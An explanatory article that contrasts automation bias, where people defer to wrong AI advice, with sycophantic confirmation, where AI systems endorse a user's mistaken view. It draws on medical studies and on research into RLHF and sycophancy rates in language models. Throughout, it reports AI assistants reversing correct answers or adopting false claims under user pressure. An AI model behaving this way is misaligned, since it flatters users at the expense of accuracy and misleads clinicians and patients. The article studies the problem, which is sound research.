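# Automation bias and sycophantic confirmation: two ways AI advice leads to wrong decisions

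## What are automation bias and sycophantic confirmation?

Automation bias and sycophantic confirmation are two ways AI advice can lead a person to a wrong decision. In automation bias, the person relies too much on an automated system, typically by dropping a correct judgment to follow wrong advice. In sycophantic confirmation, the person is already wrong, and the AI endorses the mistake because the person believes it. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described automation bias in the 1990s. Researchers began studying sycophancy in AI much later, with language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots.

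Automation bias and sycophantic confirmation can lead to results that look alike, as an invented hospital case shows. A patient with a blood clot in the lung comes in short of breath. The doctor suspects the clot, but the AI system she consults answers "pneumonia", so she defers to it and prescribes antibiotics. In a second version, a different doctor sees the same patient and thinks of pneumonia from the start. He types in the symptoms and adds that this looks like pneumonia to him. The system replies that the findings fit pneumonia well, and he prescribes antibiotics. If he had typed in only the symptoms, the system would have named the clot.

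The two charts are identical. In each, the AI and the doctor both answer pneumonia, and nobody treats the clot. An auditor could not tell the cases apart by counting wrong final diagnoses, since there is one in each, or by comparing the AI's output with the doctor's final diagnosis, since they match both times. The cases differ in what each doctor thought before the AI answered, and in whether the AI's input included that opinion.

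### Three steps and eight outcomes

Telling the cases apart therefore requires recording three steps: the person's initial judgment before any advice, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini used this scheme in *Calibrating Reliance* to analyse simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI's second opinion and then decided. They score each step 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which gives eight possible patterns, each written as a three-digit code.

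| Code | Initial judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | Correct agreement |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | The person abandons a right answer that the AI shared |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | The person rejects wrong advice |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | The person gives up a right answer for a wrong one: **automation bias** |
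| 011 | wrong | right | right | The person accepts a correction |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | The person refuses a correction |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | The person reaches the right answer in spite of the advice |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | All three are wrong: **sycophantic confirmation** lies here, among other things |

Four of the eight patterns end in a wrong decision, and three of those have names in the medical literature. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis on physicians who work with AI, calls 100 a false conflict error, where the clinician was right and an incorrect AI persuaded them otherwise. The doctor who gave up the blood clot diagnosis made this error. A true conflict error is 010, where the clinician was wrong and did not follow correct advice. A false confirmation error is 000, where an incorrect AI confirms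 an incorrect clinician, as happened to the doctor who had pneumonia in mind all along.

The codes record what happened but not why, so a single 100 does not prove that anyone was biased. Someone who sensibly follows an adviser that is nearly always right will sometimes follow wrong advice. Cabitza and colleagues therefore use the neutral word "misuse" for the 100 cases and reserve "automation bias" for a tendency, which they estimate by comparing how often people gave in to wrong advice with how often they resisted it.

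The 000 pattern is an even less reliable sign of false confirmation. When only two answers are possible, such as fracture or no fracture, a wrong person and a wrong AI must have given the same answer. With twenty candidate diagnoses, they can give different wrong answers, in which case the AI hasn't confirmed the person's judgment. False confirmation therefore also requires the advice to match the initial judgment, a condition the code leaves out.

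A person's confidence can change even when their answer doesn't. Cabitza and colleagues asked participants how sure they were before and after the advice. They count a 000 case, in which the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, as appropriate reliance if confidence fell, because the person had at least become more doubtful of a wrong answer. Entrenchment is the opposite change, in which a person becomes surer of a mistake, or checks it less, after an AI agrees with it. Counting right and wrong answers does not detect entrenchment.

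### Automation bias: a term from the cockpit

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept of automation bias to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. They were studying pilots when airlines were handing navigation, fuel planning and fault detection over to flight computers, largely to reduce human error. They worried that crews would treat the computer's cues as a shortcut and stop looking for and weighing information themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it.

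One of Skitka's experiments produced both. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. The flights included 100 events that required a button press, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and for another six it gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate.

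Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and so had to watch the gauges themselves. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid in Skitka's experiment was useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for the others. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was 94%. A simple belief that the aid could not be wrong therefore does not explain why they followed its wrong recommendations, although Rosbach and colleagues, among others, describe automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible.

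Later definitions keep the core idea but don't limit it to aviation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental work and concluded that automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and applies the term to AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis.

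Many studies of AI advice now use a narrower meaning, which fits the three-step record. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They counted automation bias only when an expert replaced a correct independent estimate with a wrong one after faulty AI guidance, which medical researchers call a negative consultation. The rate was about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, uses a similar rule. If the AI contradicted a person's first identification and the person switched to the AI's answer, the study counts the switch as automation bias when that answer was wrong.

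The narrow meaning makes it easier to attribute an error to the advice, because the person started with the right answer. But it covers less than Mosier and Skitka intended. Skitka recorded no initial judgment before the aid gave its advice, so a student who pressed the wrong button may have read the gauge correctly and overruled it, or may never have looked. Both are commission errors in her sense, but only the first would be scored 100. Omission errors fit the scheme only in part. If a radiologist spots a shadow but dismisses it because the AI did not mark it, that is a 100 error, with the missing mark counted as the advice. But a radiologist who relies on the AI to point out shadows, and so never forms a view, has no initial judgment to score.

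### Sycophancy and confirmation bias

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to shift its answer toward the view that the user has stated or implied, at the expense of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe it as giving answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than the facts. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader definition that includes excessive or uncritical validation of anything the user asserts, including opinions and feelings as well as factual claims. The paper also notes that a human flatterer wants something, such as a promotion or a sale, while an AI system has no such interest and agrees because of its training data, training objectives and design.

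On their account, a sycophantic answer can be accurate. If the doctor who mentions pneumonia is right, a system that leans toward his view gives him a correct answer, but the same tendency produces an error when he is wrong. Sycophancy therefore differs from hallucination, in which a model generates claims with no basis in reality or in its data. A hallucination is defective whoever is asking, while a sycophantic answer may contain nothing false and is defective because it depends on what the user already thinks.

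*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) expresses this dependence mathematically. Suppose an adviser helps someone test an idea by supplying examples or pieces of evidence, *d*. An unbiased adviser draws them from the real-world distribution, p(*d* | true process), while a sycophantic adviser draws them from the distribution expected if the user's hypothesis *h*\* were true, p(*d* | *h*\*). Each item the sycophantic adviser supplies can still be genuine. The system that answered the doctor who suspected pneumonia may have listed real symptoms and correctly described how pneumonia causes them, but it left out the swollen calf, which a clot explains and pneumonia does not.

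Confirmation bias is easy to confuse with sycophancy because both leave a person more attached to what they already believed. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines confirmation bias as the inclination to favour information that aligns with one's existing beliefs. It is a habit of the person receiving advice, whereas sycophancy is a property of the adviser. A doctor who suspects pneumonia can show confirmation bias with a printed textbook by reading the pages on pneumonia and skipping the pages on clots, even though the textbook's contents are the same for every reader.

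Sycophancy can also mislead someone with no confirmation bias. The agent in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is an idealised reasoner who updates correctly on the evidence it receives. If the adviser selects that evidence to fit the agent's hypothesis, the agent can still become certain of something it ought to doubt. In real people, sycophancy and confirmation bias presumably compound, because the adviser removes evidence that conflicts with the belief and the person looks less hard for it. In a study of eleven physicians, Rosenbacke linked errors to confirmation bias when a physician sought no further information after the AI had confirmed an incorrect diagnosis. Correcting that habit would not change the AI's answer.

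### Sycophantic and coincidental confirmation

An AI can also endorse a mistake without any sycophancy. Suppose the hospital's system receives the chest X-ray and blood results but not the doctor's opinion. It answers "pneumonia" because it misinterprets a hazy patch on the X-ray, just as the doctor did, and he feels confirmed. This is coincidental confirmation, in which the AI gives independent advice (advice produced without access to the user's judgment) but makes the same mistake as the user. "Coincidental" does not imply that the match is a fluke, since the same misleading image can cause both errors.

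"Sycophantic confirmation" is a descriptive name, not an established technical term. Medical writers use "false confirmation" for both sycophantic and coincidental confirmation. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2025), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, define it as AI erroneously validating an incorrect human decision, which applies whether or not the AI knew the decision. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who diagnose themselves with AI help, takes the term from pathology research, where it referred to AI recommendations that matched a pathologist's own flawed estimate. The distinction may hardly matter to the person receiving the advice, since both kinds of agreement look the same on the screen. It matters more for preventing the error, because hiding the doctor's opinion from the AI would remove sycophantic confirmation but not coincidental confirmation.

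To distinguish the two kinds of error, one can give the AI the same case again without the user's view. If its answer changes from "pneumonia" to "blood clot", the doctor's remark was responsible. If the answer is still "pneumonia", the system would have been wrong even without the remark. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a fair test needs many repetitions.

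Even if the doctor's remark changed the AI's answer, it may not have changed the outcome. Had the AI said "blood clot", the doctor might still have stuck with pneumonia, which would have turned a 000 into a 010 and left the patient no better off. A missed correction is the stricter case, in which an error remains after agreeing advice but independent advice would have fixed it. For that, the AI would have to have been right on its own, and the person would have to have listened.

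In automation bias, the AI's advice changes the person's judgment, whereas in sycophantic confirmation, the person's stated opinion changes the AI's advice. In the automation bias example, the AI would have answered "pneumonia" whatever the doctor thought, and she moved toward that answer. In the sycophancy example, the doctor kept his opinion and the AI's answer moved toward it. An experimenter can therefore test for automation bias by holding the case fixed, varying the advice and observing whether the person's judgment changes. To test for sycophancy, the experimenter varies the user's stated opinion, again with the case fixed, and observes whether the AI's advice changes.

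Du and colleagues note that a language model may begin with a counter-argument and then concede when the user presses the point. If the system had first suggested a blood clot to the doctor with pneumonia in mind, then apologised and agreed on pneumonia when the doctor objected, the case would be recorded as 010 or 000, depending on which reply was counted as the advice. People also state views they do not hold. A doctor who firmly suspects a clot may ask, to be thorough, whether it could be pneumonia. If the system treats the question as her view and agrees, and she then abandons the clot diagnosis, her error is recorded as 100 and counts as automation bias, although the wrong advice came from sycophancy.

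## Why do people give up a correct judgment for wrong advice?

The doctor who suspected a blood clot but prescribed antibiotics had several chances to keep her diagnosis. After seeing the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia, she had to decide whether to examine the evidence again, how much weight to give the AI's answer, and which diagnosis to act on. Psychologists have proposed explanations for why people go wrong at each of these points, but the explanations overlap, and most experiments measure the outcome without showing which explanation accounts for it.

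### From disagreement to deference

The oldest explanation, which Mosier and Skitka had in mind when they studied pilots, is that following the machine saves effort. Rereading a scan, for example, takes time and concentration, while the system's answer is already on the screen.

If people save effort this way, they should look less, and one eye-tracking experiment suggests that they do. Radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly marked cancer cases as clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also fixed their gaze less often and for less time in those cases. Some presumably never saw the cancer on that reading, so they failed to form a correct judgment rather than giving one up.

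People are more tempted to skip checking advice when checking takes more effort. A pathologist who doubts an AI's estimate of the share of tumour cells in an image would have to count the cells, which takes too long for routine work. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers mostly link automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but have also found it in people doing only one, possibly because the output was hard to verify.

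If checking does not settle the matter, the person has to choose whom to believe. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray described this choice as a trade-off between trust in the automation and confidence in oneself. A doctor may therefore defer because she overrates the machine or because she underrates herself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their mammogram ratings after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When residents changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

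Following an AI's advice is often sensible. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, only two answers are possible, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. If she cannot tell who is right in a given case, her best policy is to follow the AI whenever they disagree, which corrects 18 of her mistakes but also makes her give up 8 correct answers.

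A person can also end up with a wrong answer without deferring at all, through anchoring, the tendency to give disproportionate weight to an initial piece of information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that even an irrelevant number pulls people's later estimates towards it. Researchers who study numerical advice measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

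Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI gives 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20% and a laboratory test requires at least 25%, the compromise leads her to accept a sample she would have correctly rejected.

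According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, it is generally rational to move about halfway from one's own estimate toward the advice, a weight of about 0.5, when the advice is well intentioned and independent of that estimate. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although general practitioners in one study of cancer risk gave an AI's estimates a weight of about 0.54.

### Negative consultations

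In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt proposed measuring automation bias by counting negative consultations (the "100" pattern), in which a person gives up a correct judgment for wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues favour this measure because it separates automation bias from other errors of thinking.

Goddard's measure is the cleanest test because it takes the person's initial judgment into account. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, used a looser rule that counted any response matching the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. That rule counts a resident as biased even if they would have chosen the same wrong category without help. Goddard's measure excludes that resident because the AI had no correct judgment to overturn.

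Researchers can ask for the initial judgment just before they show the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared answers before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. However, people who have just committed to an answer may defend it more than they would at work. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the unaided judgment in a separate session weeks earlier, but people's answers also vary between sessions for reasons unrelated to the advice, and some of that variation will look like a negative consultation.

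According to Rosbach and colleagues, Goddard's review found rates of this error between 6% and 11% across medical fields. The imaginary doctor who sensibly followed a better AI would have a rate of 8%, so a rate in this range does not show that anyone reasoned badly. Judging that also requires knowing how many mistakes the advice corrected. A person can only make this error when they are right and the AI is wrong. If such cases are rare, the rate over all decisions will be low even among people who follow the wrong advice every time. Reliance ratios avoid this problem by counting only the cases in which the error was possible.

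### Pathologists and tumour cell estimates

Rosbach and colleagues tested 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half of these 28 experts had over 15 years of experience. Tumour cell estimates matter because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to be reliable. The researchers used the 25% minimum for direct DNA sequencing and scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

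The advice came from a working cell-detection system, so its errors were real. The system was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and substantially wrong on many of the others. The display also showed the cells the system had detected and other explanations of its output. In both the unaided and AI-assisted rounds, participants judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

The AI made estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the changes that would have affected a clinical decision were wrong slightly more often than right. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, participants moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to the AI's side. In 29 of these the AI corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 it overturned a correct judgment, which gives the 7% rate (38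 of 560).

Participants gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own unaided estimate. In a regression predicting their final estimate, the coefficient was 0.44 for the AI's prediction and 0.55 for their own estimate. The AI's prediction influenced them less when it was further from the truth than their own estimate, but it still influenced them.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. No group estimated the images twice without AI, and experts are known to vary widely on this task. A second unaided estimate would sometimes have been closer to the AI's by chance, since the expert and the AI were both responding to the same image. For the same reason, in some of the 38 negative consultations, the expert might have made the same change without AI. Rosbach and colleagues caution that such regressions are hard to interpret when the adviser and the person being advised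 share the same information.

Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. It did increase reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The errors in negative consultations also appeared to be larger, with final estimates off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That seems too strong for 19 cases in each condition, with standard deviations of around 20 points and no significance test.

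More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, so participants with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, other things equal. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that having AI support reassures people and so makes them more willing to follow it. People may just as well have felt surer because they had moved towards the AI's answer.

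### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which served as training and may have built up trust, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

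| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in the table between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. It does not show how often radiologists gave up a correct judgment, because they did not commit to a rating before they saw the suggestion. The researchers also acknowledged that they had made no comparison with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and correct suggestions raised it by about 30.

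The experiment also doesn't show how many of the errors were negative consultations. Some radiologists who accepted a wrong category would have chosen it without the suggestion, which makes their error a 000 and not a 100. The experiment does show that the suggestions strongly influenced the ratings at every level of experience.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared a small group of radiologists' decisions with and without AI results. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked without AI in the first session and saw invented AI results in the other three. Those results were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth did not fully believe the cover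 story.

The AI labelled four cancer cases normal. The radiologists missed the cancer in only 2.7% of readings of these cases without AI, but in 20.7% to 33.0% when they saw the wrong label, depending on how the researchers presented it. Nearly all of these errors replaced a correct decision. The AI also labelled eight healthy cases abnormal. The radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up in 51.4% of readings of these cases without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it, so more than half of the errors with AI could have been mistakes that they would have made anyway. Counting only wrong final decisions would have attributed all of these errors to the AI.

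Radiologists may also follow wrong advice because they fear being sued, a motive that has little to do with effort or trust. In some sessions of the experiment, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in others that they would not. Unnecessary follow-ups were more common when the results stayed on file, at 86.0% against 80.5%. Missed cancers were also more common, at 33.0% against 26.7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when there is a record of the disagreement, since agreeing looks safer if someone later sues. If so, a radiologist might still believe the correct judgment but act on the wrong advice.

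### Physicians and language models

Advice from a language model may be harder to dismiss than a label on an X-ray, because it comes in fluent prose and often with reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice from such a model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

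Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the recommendations in the second group contained no inserted error, so these averages probably understate the effect of the flawed ones. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

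The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice, even among physicians trained to question it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that physicians would have done better on their own. Some of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the group given wrong advice did not get, rather than correct judgments that it gave up. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but this is accurate only in the broad sense of the term, because the main results do not separate physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis from those who never had one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence that relying on AI impairs performance comes from single or design-limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

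Written cases also have no consequences for patients. Some evidence comes from practice, but it concerns older automated systems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the interpretation in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

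### Experience, time pressure and conflicting results

Less experienced people are generally easier to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, twice the drop among all participants. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

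It is less clear how well experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that marked some harmless features as suspicious. Each group's results included 30 readings of scans with these false marks. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of the 30 without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, by contrast, rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

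The difference may come partly from the tasks. An expert can look at a marked artery and recognise a harmless variation, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories requires judging the whole image, with no single spot to check. The rest may be because some of the mammograms were hard even for experts, which could not be checked because the experiment had no unaided ratings. The aneurysm result is also based on only 30 readings per group. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced clinicians who rely less on AI may also ignore it when it is right.

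Findings on time pressure conflict more directly. The usual theory is that people who are short of time have less attention available, so they rely more on the machine. The pathologists' higher reliance under the countdown fits this theory, as does an earlier study by Rice and colleagues. Rieger and Manzey, however, found that people relied on automation less when time was critical. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task. Reliance may sometimes fall because reading the system's advice takes time, and a person in a hurry may find it quicker to act on a first impression.

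## Why does an AI endorse a judgment that is already wrong?

The AI agreed with the doctor who suspected pneumonia because he had put his opinion in the question. The usual explanation is that developers train AI assistants on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A rival explanation is that a language model gives weight to any claim in the text it receives, including the user's opinion, regardless of who made it. Some evidence supports each explanation.

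### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then tune it into an assistant. Much of this tuning uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers adjust the assistant to produce answers that score higher. If raters pick agreeing answers a little too often, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant agrees with users more, even if nobody intended flattery.

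Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias can grow. Reward models commonly assume that raters' choices depend on the difference between the two answers' rewards, *r*:

P(raters prefer *y* to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

In the idealised case, tuning then reweights every answer by its reward:

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(*β* × *r*(*y*))

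Here *β* measures how hard the developers optimise. Suppose the model can only agree on pneumonia or name the clot, and raters choose agreement 60% of the time. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power *β*. A model that agreed 20% of the time before tuning would agree 27% of the time at *β* = 1 and 65% at *β* = 5. One that started at 0.1% would still agree less than 1% of the time at *β* = 5, because its starting odds were so low.

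Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a model agree more often, even if corrections score better on average. In every configuration that Shapira and colleagues tested, reward gaps shifted the model's behaviour. But optimisation only amplifies a bias already in the reward, so this explanation depends on whether raters have that bias.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that bias in about 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance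 of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Raters may also reward a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers two replies to a user who had stated a misconception, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to have their own views confirmed does not explain their errors. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. This was a hard test because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 drafts.

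Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

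Later work confirmed that raters lean towards agreement, but found that the tendency was weak and varied between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reported that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

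Much of the raters' preference for agreeable answers was reasonable, because the user was right. For valid factual claims, raters favored the more agreeable answer by over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How much raters reward unwarranted agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do.

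Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery. The results do weaken it, but the researchers did not train a model on the data, and the amplification formula shows that a weak preference can still have a large effect. A reward model could also learn to favor agreement from the many cases in which the user was right, and then reward agreement when the user is wrong.

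Developers now also use AI judges to score answers, and these can introduce bias too. In another experiment, the same researchers had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen as likely to favour agreement. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on each rubric and on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9% with their opposites. The effect was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. For 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

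### Adoption and reversal

An assistant can endorse a user's mistake in two ways. In adoption, the user's first message contains the error and the assistant's answer repeats it. In reversal, the assistant first answers correctly, then changes its answer when the user pushes back. The doctor who typed his suspicion next to the symptoms was a case of adoption, so nothing on his screen suggested a clot. In a reversal, he would at least have seen the right diagnosis once.

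Ping, Çarık and colleagues measured both in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026). They gave 500 health questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question came with a plausible but false claim that a physician had checked. They varied the user's stated role, the evidence offered for the claim, when the claim appeared, and whether the model's instructions contained the correct answer. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times per question and model, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

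Adoption occurred in 2.53% of trials and reversal in 6.99%. The reversal rate covers only trials in which the model's first answer was correct, while the adoption rate also includes questions the model might have got wrong on its own. In some of those cases, the model may have confirmed the wrong judgment by coincidence, so the true gap between the two rates is probably wider.

| Condition | Adoption | Reversal |
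|---|---|---|
| User claims to be a layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| User claims to be a nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| User claims to be a medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| User claims to be a physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |
| No evidence for the false claim | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One fabricated source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several fabricated sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| Correct answer missing from instructions | 3.73% | 7.80% |
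| Correct answer in instructions | 1.34% | 6.30% |

After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of a reversal were 2.62 times as high for physicians, whose decisions affect patients most directly, as for laypeople. Giving the models the correct answer cut adoption by almost two thirds but reversal by only a fifth, so missing knowledge seems to explain much of the adoption but little of the reversal.

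Fabricated evidence made models more likely to adopt a user's claim stated at the start, but less likely to reverse their answer when challenged later. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model has to answer the question and assess the evidence at the same time when they arrive together, but can concentrate on the evidence when it arrives later. The written reasoning of two of the models fits this account. When fabricated sources were present, 24.1% of their sentences assessed the user and the claim after a challenge, compared with 18.2% when the claim came first.

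The same reasoning texts suggest why models reverse their answers. After a challenge, models gave in less than 2% of the time when they spent little of their reasoning re-examining their answer, but about 77% of the time when they spent more than 40% of it doing so. This is only an association, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The rates also depended heavily on the type of question. Questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk produced a combined rate of 16.6%, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other types. Reversal is not always the more common form of sycophancy. SycEval, an earlier benchmark that drew medical questions from the same collection but tested three commercial models, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first.

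### Does it matter how wrong the user is?

Ping's false claims were all meant to be plausible. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, varied how far the user's belief was from the truth. They tested nine models on 1,391 cases, with another AI playing the patient. The patient described the symptoms, received a diagnosis and then insisted for three turns on a different explanation, without adding any symptoms. This explanation could be a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or a disease that does not exist. The study therefore measures how models respond to pushback, but some first diagnoses were already wrong, so not every switch abandoned a correct one.

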